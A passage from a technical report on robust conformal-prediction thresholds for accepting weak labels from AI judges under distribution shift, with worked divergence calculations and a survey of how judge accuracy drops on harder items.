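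If k exceeds n, the threshold is infinite. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, turn this into a minimum sample size:

n ≥ L/(1 − L).

With the minimum number of calibration items, the threshold is the largest calibration score. For a KL budget of 0.5, that minimum is 3,821 items, so the corrected rule gives a user with 1,000 patches an infinite threshold. The uncorrected rule would set the threshold to the largest of the 1,000 scores and guarantee 87.3% coverage, which some users may prefer to no threshold.

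### Robust levels for a 90% target

For the chi-squared divergence, g has a closed form:

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)), or 0 if this is negative.

Cauchois and colleagues print this formula beside f(t) = (t − 1)², but the 2 under the root belongs to f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the version they define earlier. Without the ½ in f, the 2 disappears from the formula. At ρ = 0.1, the robust level is 0.973 with the ½ and 0.961 without it. Measuring the divergence without the ½ and then applying the printed formula makes the threshold stricter than necessary. Measuring with the ½ and leaving out the 2 is the dangerous mistake, because it makes the threshold too low.

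Cauchois and colleagues' proof doesn't cover total variation (TV), because it assumes that f(t)/t increases without limit, and the f for TV doesn't meet that condition. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless use the TV case, with g(β) = max(0, β − r). Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove it without the growth assumption, as a special case of a Lévy-Prokhorov ball. They show that the worst-case quantile at level 1 − α is the ordinary quantile at level 1 − α + r. In their worst case for α = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the scores between the 90th and 95th percentiles all move up to the 95th. Once r reaches α, the shift can move enough probability to arbitrarily high scores that any finite threshold can fail.

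Both versions are in current use. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) present both in *When Environments Shift*, for planning a robot's path among moving agents. The finite-sample rule they quote from Aolaritei and colleagues is one score stricter than the direct TV argument requires. For r = 0.05 and 1,000 patches, it selects the 952nd score instead of the 951st.

For α = 0.10, the table gives the robust level and the smallest calibration set that yields a finite threshold. An ordinary threshold has level 0.90 and needs nine calibration items.

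| Budget | KL level | Smallest n | Chi-squared level | Smallest n | TV level | Smallest n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.937 | 15 | 0.935 | 15 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 0.969 | 31 | 0.961 | 25 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 0.983 | 60 | 0.973 | 36 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 3,821 | 0.992 | 118 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.999998 | about 569,000 | 0.995 | 218 | none | none |

### Why equal budgets lead to such different levels

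One minus the robust level is the share of verifiable items that the threshold may miss. In the worst case, scores above the threshold occur in 10% of hard items. With a chi-squared budget of 0.1, the highest scores can go from 2.7% of verifiable items to 10% of hard items, a factor of 3.7. With a KL budget of 0.1, they can go from 1.7% to 10%, a factor of 6. The robust level therefore depends on how much divergence it takes to make rare scores more common.

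Under KL, this cost grows only with the logarithm of the factor. Once L is close to 1,

1 − L ≈ exp(−(ρ + H)/α),

where H = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α), which is 0.325 for α = 0.10. Each additional 0.1 of budget therefore divides the permitted miss rate on verifiable items by e, about 2.7. Five such steps, from a budget of 0.5 to one of 1, divide it by almost 150.

Under chi-squared, the divergence per unit of target probability grows in proportion to the inflation factor, so inflating very rare scores adds a lot of divergence. For a large divergence budget ρ, the permitted miss rate 1 − L is roughly α²/(2ρ), so doubling the budget only about halves it.

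TV distance measures how much probability moves, however rare the scores it moves to. Moving 10% of the probability onto scores that never occur among verifiable items gives a TV distance of 0.10, so no finite threshold can hold for every shift within a TV distance of 0.10 or more.

A stricter coverage target widens the gap in calibration size between divergences. At a budget of 0.1, raising coverage from 90% to 99% increases the minimum calibration set from 36 to about 2,200 items for chi-squared, and from 60 to about six million for KL. A gate that accepts few weak labels needs a strict target (a small α) to keep its error bound low.

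The same shift has a different size under each divergence, so the table doesn't show that chi-squared budgets always require a less strict threshold than KL budgets, or that TV is useless beyond small shifts. Two invented shifts show how much this can matter.

- In the patch example, wrong answers rise from 10% of tested patches to 35% of untested ones, and the model's confidence is otherwise the same.
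- In another pile, 5% of the hard items have scores so high that only one verifiable item in 10,000 reaches them. The remaining scores are distributed alike in both piles.

For each shift, the table gives its exact size and the robust level for a budget of that size. The last row gives the level that would be enough if the user knew the shift exactly.

| | More wrong answers | Rare high scores |
|---|---|---|
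| TV: size, level | 0.25, none | 0.050, 0.950 |
| KL: size, level | 0.227, 0.996 | 0.262, 0.997 |
| Chi-squared: size, level | 0.347, 0.989 | 12.5, 0.9996 |
| Level needed for this shift | 0.971 | 0.947 |

TV fails on the first shift and is almost exact on the second. Chi-squared does best on the first and worst on the second, because it heavily penalises the 500-fold increase in the rare scores. No divergence is best for every shift. A user who can justify a budget for each of several divergences may use the lowest resulting threshold.

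The robust level is higher than the level needed because the threshold must hold for every distribution in the ball. In the first shift, every wrong answer becomes 3.5 times as common. A chi-squared ball of the same size also contains a distribution in which the top 1.1% of scores become 8.7 times as common, and the KL ball contains one in which the top 0.4% become 24 times as common. As a result, the chi-squared and KL thresholds would reach 96.0% and 98.5% coverage on the actual untested patches, well above the 90% the user asked for.

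Converting one kind of budget into another makes the threshold even more needlessly strict. TV is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, so a KL budget of 0.01 implies a TV distance of at most 0.071. For a 90% target, using this TV bound raises the required level to 0.971, while calculating directly with KL raises it only to 0.937. If the KL budget is 0.02 or more, the TV bound gives no finite threshold at that target.

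### The order of the two distributions, and scores with no precedent

The budget limits the divergence of Q, the hard distribution, from P, which for KL means KL(Q‖P). Reversing the order substantially changes the required threshold. KL(P‖Q) weights each score by how common it is among verifiable items, so new scores that appear only among hard items add very little. Moving 10% of the probability onto such scores gives a KL(P‖Q) of −ln 0.9, or 0.105, and at that budget no finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage. A budget of 0.1 on KL(P‖Q) requires a level of 0.9991, compared with 0.983 for the same budget on KL(Q‖P).

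It is easy to use the KL divergence in the wrong direction when the estimate comes from elsewhere. In the patch example, KL is 0.227 with the hard pile first and 0.168 with it second. Using 0.168 in Cauchois and colleagues' formula gives a level of 0.992 instead of 0.996, which allows nearly twice as many misses on tested patches.

When Q is the first argument, KL and chi-squared are infinite if any score, however rare, occurs among hard items but never among verifiable ones. No finite budget then covers the shift, even when the TV distance is tiny. Aolaritei and colleagues name this as a limitation of f-divergence balls and one of their reasons for using a different distance.

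A finite KL or chi-squared budget therefore requires the same assumption as the multiplicative bound, that every kind of mistake on hard items also happens, at some rate, on verifiable ones. The calibration set can't confirm this. If a kind of mistake occurs on one verifiable item in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no instance of it, just like a sample from a set where the mistake never occurs.

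### When the shift is larger than the budget

Theorem 1 still gives a guarantee when the true divergence exceeds the budget, because it evaluates the threshold with ρ*. The next table compares the coverage guaranteed on hard items by an ordinary threshold and by one built for a budget of 0.1. Both target 90% coverage, and the figures leave out the small effects of a finite calibration set.

| True divergence | KL, ordinary | KL, budget 0.1 | Chi-squared, ordinary | Chi-squared, budget 0.1 |
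|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74.3% | 90.0% | 76.6% | 90.0% |
| 0.2 | 66.8% | 85.3% | 71.0% | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 74.2% | 60.0% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 31.1% | 59.4% | 47.6% | 74.3% |

Cauchois and colleagues call this degradation graceful, which is accurate for moderate errors in the budget. Underestimating a KL divergence by half lowers guaranteed coverage by less than five points. Underestimating it tenfold lowers guaranteed coverage by about 31 points, although the guarantee is still far higher than an ordinary threshold's. The calculation is simpler for TV, since each point of distance beyond the budget lowers coverage by at most one point.

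A user would need to know ρ* to pick the right row, so the table is mainly useful for judging how much a wrong budget would matter. Actual coverage may also be much higher than the guarantee if the shift is not the worst one of its size.

### A fixed budget on nine regression datasets

Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on the same nine regression datasets on which mild reweighting had caused ordinary 95% intervals to miss their target coverage. They split each dataset equally into training, calibration and test sets, then weighted each test item in proportion to exp(a · v), where v is the item's position along the inputs' main direction of variation and a, the strength of the reweighting, ranged from −0.64 to 0.64.

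They fixed the chi-squared budget at 0.01 for every dataset, which was roughly the median divergence between the original and reweighted test data across all datasets and strengths. For α = 0.05, this budget raises the level from 0.95 to about 0.97, with or without the ½ in the definition of chi-squared.

Coverage improved clearly on five datasets, where the average was consistently above 95%. The ordinary intervals had missed the target on all five. The divergences that Cauchois and colleagues report for them are:

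| Dataset | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|
| Delta ailerons | 0.02 |
| Abalone | 0.03 |
| Kinematics | 0.04 |
| Puma | 0.05 |
| Airfoil | 3.65 |

The paper reports higher divergences for the remaining four datasets. One of them, ailerons, still reached its target, but the paper does not count banking, Boston housing or California housing among the successes. Results with KL divergence were similar.

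All five divergences in the table exceed the budget of 0.01, so the theorem does not guarantee 95% coverage on any of these datasets at the reported divergence. The guaranteed coverage is about 92% at a divergence of 0.05 and only about 53% at 3.65. Cauchois and colleagues describe the five values as roughly in the range they expected, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for airfoil.

The most likely explanation is that the reported numbers measure differences between whole datasets, while coverage depends only on the scores. Reweighting the inputs can change the data greatly while barely changing the prediction errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a modest budget can protect against shifts that look much larger than that budget, but weaker evidence that a budget based on whole items predicts when protection will fail.

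The design also gave the method an advantage it would not have with unverifiable items. Reweighting changes how often existing items count but adds no new ones, so every score in the shifted test set had already occurred before the shift, and the divergence was always finite. Cauchois and colleagues also applied the method to remade image benchmarks, where they had not created the shift themselves, using budgets estimated from the calibration data.

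In a small example for total variation (TV), Zhao and colleagues simulated an F-16 that must stay above a certain height and predicted the last few time steps of each flight. Random noise in the flight path had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. From samples of both, they set a TV budget of 0.142 for a coverage target of 80%.

The robust level was therefore 0.942, which with 2,000 calibration flights sets the threshold at the 1,885th score instead of the 1,601st. In 50 repetitions with 100 test flights each, the most direct method reached the 80% target only in its robust version. Two other methods, which are more cautious and also show which part of a requirement might fail, reached 80% even without the allowance for the shift. At a 90% target, the same budget of 0.142 would leave no finite threshold. Setting the budget also required test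 flights with known outcomes.

### A finite threshold can still accept nothing

If the robust level is below 1, a large enough calibration set gives a finite threshold. The number of labels a gate accepts at that threshold depends on the scores.

In the patch example, with a KL budget of 0.227, the exact size of the shift, the threshold is the 997th lowest of the 1,000 scores. The 900 lowest scores belong to correct labels, so the threshold is the score of a mistake, and the model was more confident in only three other mistakes. The gate accepts a label only if the model is more confident in it than it was in that mistake.

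If the model's confidence is usually much higher for correct labels than for wrong ones, many correct labels pass the gate. If its confidence has the same distribution for both, the gate accepts only 3% or 4% of labels, and about 35% of the accepted labels on untested patches are wrong, the same error rate as without a gate. Coverage is still above 98% because nearly every prediction set contains both labels.

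Tied scores can stop the gate from accepting any labels, even when the calibration set is more than eight times the minimum size. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 to the wrong label on ten of the 1,000 tested patches, which can easily happen when an AI judge rounds its confidence to whole percentages. The ten highest scores are then all 1. With a chi-squared budget of 0.5, the robust level is only 0.992, but the robust threshold is the 993rd-lowest score, which is one of these ten. No label can score above 1, so every prediction set contains both labels and the gate accepts nothing.

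## How far apart are verifiable and unverifiable items likely to be?

A robust threshold needs a divergence budget, which is an upper limit on how far the target items differ from the calibration items. The calibration data don't supply this limit. Measured accuracies give only a lower limit on the difference between two sets of items. The upper limit can only come from labels on the harder target items or from an assumption about them.

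### What a drop in accuracy proves

The divergence between the verifiable and unverifiable items is at least the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions whose success probabilities are the labeller's accuracies on the two sets. For KL and chi-squared, this minimum depends on the labeller's accuracy on the verifiable items as well as the size of the drop in accuracy on the unverifiable ones. The table gives the minimum divergences for three drops of 25 percentage points.

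| Accuracy, easy to hard | TV | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 50% | 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.167 |
| 90% to 65% | 0.25 | 0.227 | 0.347 |
| 99% to 74% | 0.25 | 0.632 | 3.16 |

Mistakes become twice as common in the first row and 26 times as common in the last. A labeller that is nearly perfect on the calibration items can therefore require a much larger KL budget than a mediocre one. If we know only the size of the drop, D, KL and chi-squared are each at least 2D², or 0.125 for a 25-point drop.

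Coverage depends on scores, so we would like these bounds to hold for scores too. With two labels they do, because the true label's score determines whether the labeller was right. With three or more, a true label with probability 0.4 may be the labeller's first or second choice, so a drop in accuracy bounds only the divergence between whole items, and the scores could be closer together. A drop in coverage still bounds the divergence between scores, because the score determines whether an item is covered.

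The true divergence can be far above these minimums. If the small model gives a confident wrong label to 1% of tested patches and a hesitant wrong label to 9%, and these shares are 15% and 20% on untested patches, accuracy still falls from 90% to 65%, and TV over the three outcomes is still 0.25. But KL is now 0.354, and chi-squared is 1.08, three times the value accuracy alone gives.

Errors in the checks can also make a drop look larger than it is. If the checks are wrong on a share e₁ of the easy items and e₂ of the hard ones, the true drop may be smaller than the measured one by as much as e₁ + e₂. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. In one audit they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by automatic checkers were correct, and most of these had been rejected over language, formatting or notation. They also report that 11% of the reference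 solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, are wrong.

### Unlabelled hard items set no upper limit

To see why the data give no upper limit, suppose the small model's confidence has the same distribution whether it is right or wrong, and whether the patch is tested or untested. The model is right on 90% of tested patches. The table shows four possibilities for the untested ones.

| Accuracy on untested patches | TV | KL | Chi-squared |
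|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.25 | 0.227 | 0.347 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.511 | 0.889 |
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.303 | 4.5 |

In all four rows, the user has the same tested patches with their true labels, and the same untested patches with the same weak labels and confidences. Only the true labels of the untested patches differ, and nobody has those. Any estimate of the divergence computed from these data is therefore the same in every row. Without further assumptions, a KL estimate is a safe upper limit only if it is at least 2.303, and at that value a 90% target needs about 260 billion calibration items.

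Unlabelled hard items reveal the covariate part of the shift, such as a larger share of long patches. With two possible labels, they also give a lower bound on the TV distance between the score distributions of easy and hard items, because the model's confidence is the larger of the true label's score and one minus that score. If 60% of tested patches but 40% of untested ones get a confidence above 0.9, this distance is at least 0.20.

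This gives an upper limit only if the weak label is right equally often on verifiable and unverifiable items that look alike. Cauchois and colleagues cite Michael Jordan's argument that pure covariate shifts are no more plausible in practice than other shifts, especially where unobserved factors affect the outcome. Whether someone wrote a test for a patch could easily depend on such factors.

One could instead treat agreement among several AI judges as evidence of accuracy, but only if the judges make their mistakes fairly independently. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. If the judges make the same mistakes on hard items, their agreement will look the same as if they were right.

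The size of a conformal prediction set also seems to be a label-free sign of difficulty. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, built such sets for four AI judges that scored summaries from 1 to 5. Set size had a correlation of 0.58 with the judge's error across all judges and criteria, but the correlation within single criteria ranged from about zero to 0.34. The judges also tended to have large sets for the same documents, which Gupta and Kumar interpret as a sign that those documents are hard.

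Gupta and Kumar's prediction sets include every score within a fixed distance of the judge's score. If that distance is 2, a judge's score of 3 always produces a set of five scores, and the top score of 5 always produces a set of three. Once the distance is fixed, the size of the set depends only on the judge's score, so it can't be used to tell which of two documents with the same score is harder. Coverage reached its target for every judge and criterion, but Gupta and Kumar calibrated and tested on random halves of the same data, where no shift between calibration and test items is expected. They warn that harder documents may get smaller sets than they should.

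### When the item itself decides whether anyone can check it

The problem is worst when a feature of the item determines whether a check exists. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions with official human error rates, uses GPT-5 to judge whether a model's answer matches the official one. It tests this judge against a simple matching rule, which works only when the official answer is an integer, as it is for 227 of the 339 core questions (67%).

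On those questions, the rule could extract an answer from 70,431 of 95,072 outputs, and the judge agreed with the rule on 99.31% of those 70,431. The developers conclude that the judge has no systematic tendency to accept or reject, but their evidence covers only questions with integer answers and outputs that the rule could parse.

Like tested and untested patches, the two groups of questions don't overlap when described in full, so the budget has to be set on scores. If the judge were right on, say, 90% of the other questions, its accuracy would show only that TV is at least 0.093. KL would be at least 0.18, nearly as high as the minimum in the patch example, because the judge so rarely makes mistakes on the checked questions.

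### A target pool that includes verifiable items

Sometimes the target is a whole pool, of which a share π is verifiable. The pool's distribution is then πP + (1 − π)Q, where Q is the distribution of the unverifiable part. Subtracting P leaves (1 − π)(Q − P), and so

TV(pool, P) = (1 − π) · TV(Q, P).

The table applies this to the scores in the patch example and to the extreme case where the two kinds of item share no scores.

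| | π = 0.95 | π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool's TV from P, patch example | 0.0125 | 0.125 |
| Guaranteed coverage of the pool at α = 0.10 | 88.75% | 77.5% |
| Pool's TV from P, no scores in common | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Guaranteed coverage of the pool at α = 0.10 | 85% | 40% |

In the patch example, the KL divergence between the pool and P falls from 0.227 to 0.0008 when π = 0.95 and to 0.067 when π = 0.5. The chi-squared divergence is multiplied by exactly (1 − π)². But if some scores never occur among verifiable items, both divergences remain infinite for any π below 1.

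The distances at π = 0.95 are small because they average over a pool that is mostly verifiable items. A threshold that covers 90% of the pool misses 10%, which could include every unverifiable item, since those make up only 5% of the pool. The miss rate on the unverifiable part can be as high as the pool's miss rate divided by 1 − π, capped at 100%. For π = 0.5, a 10% miss rate on the pool allows up to 20% on the unverifiable half.

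The formula also assumes that the user wants weak labels for the verifiable items. If the user can check all of these items, the gate only has to handle the rest, and the full distance between P and Q applies. The smaller budget is appropriate when the user can check only a sample of the verifiable items, uses weak labels for everything else and cares only about the average error.

### Taking the budget from variation among the checked items

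Cauchois and colleagues propose two algorithms for choosing ρ from the calibration data alone. They argue that future data may well shift by as much as the present data vary between regions. A threshold that covers each of several subpopulations at the target rate also covers any mixture of them at that rate.

The worst-subset algorithm works as follows.

1. Choose the smallest subset size to consider, as a share δ of the calibration items. Draw many random directions through the space of item features.
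2. Along each direction, consider every "slab" of items between two parallel planes that contains at least a share δ of the items. For a given threshold, find the slab with the lowest coverage.
3. Raise the threshold until this lowest coverage reaches 1 − α in a chosen share of the directions, such as 95%.
4. Set ρ to the largest divergence that this threshold can withstand.

We can apply the algorithm to the patch example, where the model is right on 95% of short patches and 55% of long ones. One eighth of the tested patches are long. We again assume that the confidence of the model's mistakes doesn't depend on length, and we ignore sampling error.

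With δ = 1/8, the worst subset consists of the long patches. The model is wrong on 45% of them, so the threshold may miss only the most confident 22% of the model's mistakes. This gives 92.2% coverage on untested patches, where 35% of labels are wrong. With δ = 1/3, the worst subset also includes many short patches, and only 20% of its labels are wrong. The threshold then misses half of the model's mistakes, and coverage on untested patches is 82.5%.

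In the conditional version of the example, tested and untested patches look alike, and the model is wrong on 10% of tested patches of every kind, so no subset of the tested patches shows a problem.

| Shift | δ | ρ (KL) | Coverage on untested patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 1/8 | 0.076 | 92.2% |
| Covariate | 1/3 | 0.021 | 82.5% |
| Conditional | any | 0 | 65% |

The actual KL divergence between the scores is 0.227 in all three rows. A budget of 0.076 is enough in the first row because the algorithm found the right subset, and the resulting threshold suits that particular shift. The ρ it returns describes the threshold and does not estimate the distance to the hard items.

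δ also limits how large ρ can be. A subset containing a share δ of the items has a KL divergence of ln(1/δ) from the whole set and a chi-squared divergence of ½(1/δ − 1). With δ = 1/3, the algorithm therefore cannot return a ρ much above 1.10 for KL or 1 for chi-squared, however different the hard items are. A smaller δ allows a larger ρ but makes the estimate noisier, because fewer items may determine the threshold (only 125 of 1,000 patches at δ = 1/8).

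The worst-direction algorithm uses a single direction instead of random ones. It splits the calibration items in two, fits a linear regression of the nonconformity score on the item's features in one half, and looks for the worst slab along the fitted direction in the other half. This is faster, but the proof that it finds the worst shift assumes that one direction is the worst at every threshold, which Cauchois and colleagues call a strong assumption. It holds, for example, when the inputs are normally distributed and the noise grows in one direction.

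One simulation with ten inputs used standard normal inputs for calibration, then moved the mean of one input from 0 to 2. This is a large shift in the distribution of whole items, with a TV distance of 0.68 and a KL divergence of 2. But when the model's coefficients are correct, its errors are pure noise, so the distribution of scores doesn't change. In this case, the worst-subset algorithm, with δ = 1/3 and 5,000 directions, produced robust intervals only slightly wider than ordinary ones. As the coefficients became less accurate, the ordinary intervals' coverage fell badly, while the robust intervals kept their coverage over a fairly wide range of coefficient errors.

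They also tested shifts that nobody had designed. Benjamin Recht and colleagues had collected new test images for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by carefully repeating the original procedures. Averaged over 20 random splits of the original data, an ordinary threshold with a 95% target covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images, and one with a 90% target covered 80% of the new ImageNet images.

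By the same coin calculation, the scores must have shifted by at least 0.07 in TV and 0.038 in KL on CIFAR-10, and by at least 0.10 in TV and 0.044 in KL on ImageNet. The minimum chi-squared shifts are 0.052 and 0.056, both more than five times the fixed budget of 0.01 in Cauchois and colleagues' regression experiments.

Three versions of the method raised coverage on the new images by similar amounts without making the prediction sets much larger: the worst-subset algorithm, the worst-direction algorithm, and a version that replaced the regression with a classifier that separates high scores from low ones. This is encouraging because the new images probably did not differ from the old ones in the simple geometric way the algorithms assume.

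Results on the new images are still weak evidence about unverifiable items, because the people who collected those images were trying to reproduce the old distribution and could label everything, whereas untested patches are what was left after someone picked out the checkable ones. Both algorithms assume that the hard items resemble some sizeable region of the checked items, or at least differ no more than the resulting ρ allows. Cauchois and colleagues say the right level of robustness is perhaps the most glaring open question.

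### Raising the budget until the guarantee fails

A user can also calculate how large ρ can get before the guarantee fails. For a given threshold, this limit is the divergence between a coin with probability 1 − α and a coin whose probability is the threshold's level. The table shows these limits for a 90% target and 1,000 tested patches.

| Threshold | TV | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 951st score | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
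| 985th score | 0.084 | 0.103 | 0.224 |
| Highest score | 0.099 | 0.367 | 4.91 |

With 1,000 patches, no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage for every shift with a KL divergence above 0.367. For chi-squared divergence, the limit is 4.91.

Such a sweep assumes nothing about the hard items, but someone still has to judge whether the true divergence is below the break-even value. A lower bound on the divergence can only show that it is above that value. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 65%, the KL divergence is at least 0.227, so the guarantee at the 985th score does not apply. Coverage may reach the target even so, as it does in the patch example.

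### Measured drops in accuracy

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applied Burns and colleagues' framework to shifted data and proposed a way to identify reliable supervision among several weak models. Other recent studies measure how well AI judges do on easier and harder items, and their results can be converted into minimum divergences.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge the solutions without seeing the correct answer. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. As problems became harder, judges accepted fewer of the correct solutions, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of this study, judges rejected 0.6%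 of correct solutions in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest.

A likely reason is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In the hard set, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. More capable judges did better on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics their accuracy levelled off at around 65%, averaged over correct and wrong solutions. The judges included GPT-4o and the Qwen2.5 models, which are now old, so newer judges may level off at a higher accuracy.

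Error detection also depended on which model wrote the solution. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models make fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves or getting basic arithmetic wrong. The shift can therefore grow if the model that writes the patches improves after calibration, even if the tasks stay the same.

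*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers. A 70-billion-parameter model judged its own solutions to three sets of competition-style mathematics problems and accepted 485 of 500 on MATH500, 37 of 40 on AMC2023 and 25 of 30 on AIME2024. It had solved 77%, 53% and 23% of these problems, so its accuracy as a judge fell from 80% to 60% and then 33%. A drop in accuracy alone does not show whether a judge rejects too many correct answers or accepts too many wrong ones.

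Newer judges also lose accuracy on difficult items. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GLM-5.3 judged 98.0% of "nearly agree" items correctly, but only 62.3% of "ambiguous" items. Its error counts imply that ambiguous items made up about 8% of the benchmark but almost 90% of its errors, so its overall accuracy of 96.7% is a poor guide to its accuracy on them.

*VerifyBench* (2025) gives judges a reference answer to compare responses with. Its hard version consists of cases where several language models disagreed. The best judge was right on 72.4% of these, about 20 points less than on the standard version. Gupta and Joshi cite a smaller drop of 8 points for the best systems, and a drop of about 20 points for general language models. An 8-point drop implies a TV distance of at least 0.08, but if the starting accuracy is unknown, it implies a KL divergence of only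 at least 0.013.

The table gives the minimum divergences implied by the measured rates, with the harder group as Q. The first two rows cover only correct or only wrong solutions.

| Source and comparison | Easier | Harder | TV at least | KL at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: correct solutions accepted, easiest and hardest quarter | 99.4% | 51.0% | 0.48 | 1.82 |
| Zhou and colleagues: wrong solutions rejected, weaker and stronger author | 68% | 17% | 0.51 | 0.56 |
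| *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*: GLM-5.3 | 98.0% | 62.3% | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*: Claude Haiku 4.5, default reasoning | 94.4% | 70.2% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| *VerifyBench*: best judge, standard and hard version | about 92% | 72.4% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*: MATH500 and AMC2023 | 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
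| *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*: MATH500 and AIME2024 | 80% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The patch example, with a TV of 0.25 and a KL of 0.227, is therefore a fairly moderate case. Every TV value in the table is at least 0.20, twice the most that a 90% target can tolerate. Four of the seven KL values exceed 0.367, the most that any threshold based on 1,000 calibration items can tolerate.

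A smaller divergence does not always mean a better judge, because it can come partly from lower accuracy on the easier items. The judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* were right on 61.8% of ambiguous items with a basic prompt and 66.3% with a long, detailed one, but their accuracy on nearly-agree items fell from 98.1% to 93.6%. Half of the nine-point reduction in the gap came from that fall.

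### How well these measurements stand in for unverifiable items

Some of these figures probably overstate the distance that matters, because they compare the easiest items with the hardest, whereas a real calibration set usually contains some difficult items. If a quarter of the calibration items were like the ambiguous ones, GLM-5.3's minimum TV would fall from 0.36 to 0.27, and its minimum KL from 0.82 to 0.24. KL would fall so much because the calibration set would then contain plenty of the mistakes that are common among the hard items.

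Choosing hard items by judge disagreement guarantees some errors, because when judges disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. Small samples also make accuracy estimates uncertain. For the 30 AIME2024 problems, a 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy runs from about 17% to 53%, and at 53% the minimum KL is 0.19 instead of 0.51.

In other respects the figures may be too low. Accuracy is only a coarse summary of the scores, and judging is easier with a reference answer than without one. More importantly, accuracy could be computed only because somebody knew the correct answer to every one of these "hard" items. They are proxies for unverifiable items, and no measurement shows how much further accuracy falls when no answer can be checked.

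Human ratings of difficulty are not a dependable way to find better proxies. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested eight systems on questions about the EU's AI Act and found a moderate correlation between higher difficulty ratings from annotators and less correct answers. But *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such relation when LLMs were judging rather than answering questions.

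One study compared how eight human raters and 17 small open-weight models rated 1,600 summaries on four criteria. For each group, it fitted a statistical model of the ratings that allowed for the quality of the summary and the strictness of the rater. It then measured how far the actual ratings were from the expected ones, as a sign of how hard each case was to judge. Across the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion, the correlation between the human and model results was only 0.145. It was no stronger when the comparison included only models with at least seven billion parameters.

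Whether the models or humans found more cases hard depended on the criterion. By Cong and colleagues' measure, judging whether a summary agreed with its source was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for humans in 51%. Judging coherence was hard for the models in 35% of cases and for humans in 57%. A user who checks the items that people find hardest may therefore miss the ones on which an AI judge does worst.

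Another option is to break an unverifiable task into parts that are easier to evaluate, so that fewer items lack a check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses several such proposals, including debate between AI systems, and says it is unclear whether they work for fuzzy research tasks. Even where they do, checking each part doesn't rule out mistakes in how the parts fit together, and the calibration items would contain no examples of those mistakes.

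## Do plausible budgets leave a usable threshold for accepting weak labels?

A trainer who uses weak labels wants to know how many labels the gate accepts and what share of them is wrong. Coverage gives neither number directly, and its bound on the error rate among accepted labels depends on the acceptance rate. If a gate accepts a quarter of the hard items and at most 10% of the accepted labels may be wrong, accepted mistakes can make up at most 2.5% of all hard items. The coverage target therefore has to be 97.5% instead of 90%.

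The stricter target requires many more calibration items when the threshold must also withstand a shift. It raises the smallest usable calibration set from 60 items to about 5,800 under a KL budget of 0.1, and from 36 to 395 under a chi-squared budget of 0.1. Under a TV budget of 0.025 or more, no finite threshold meets the stricter target. A stricter threshold also puts both labels into more prediction sets, so the gate accepts fewer labels, and a lower acceptance rate requires an even stricter target.

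Coverage is also an average over accepted and withheld items. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, where AI judges pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 responses. Their method first uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist that has probability 1 − α of containing the response humans prefer. It then picks one response from the shortlist if the judge is confident enough, and otherwise abstains. An accepted choice can be wrong because the shortlist omits the preferred response or the judge picks the wrong response from it. The second step calibrates the error from wrong picks, ε, on accepted items, but the shortlist's coverage holds only on average over all items.

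To combine the two, Li and colleagues assume that the shortlist misses the preferred response less often as the judge's confidence rises. The probability that an accepted choice agrees with humans is then at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), which is 85.5% for ε = 0.05 and α = 0.10. Without that assumption, if the gate accepts a quarter of the items, the 10% that the shortlist misses could all be among them. Those misses would make up 40% of the accepted items, and the guarantee would fall to 57%.

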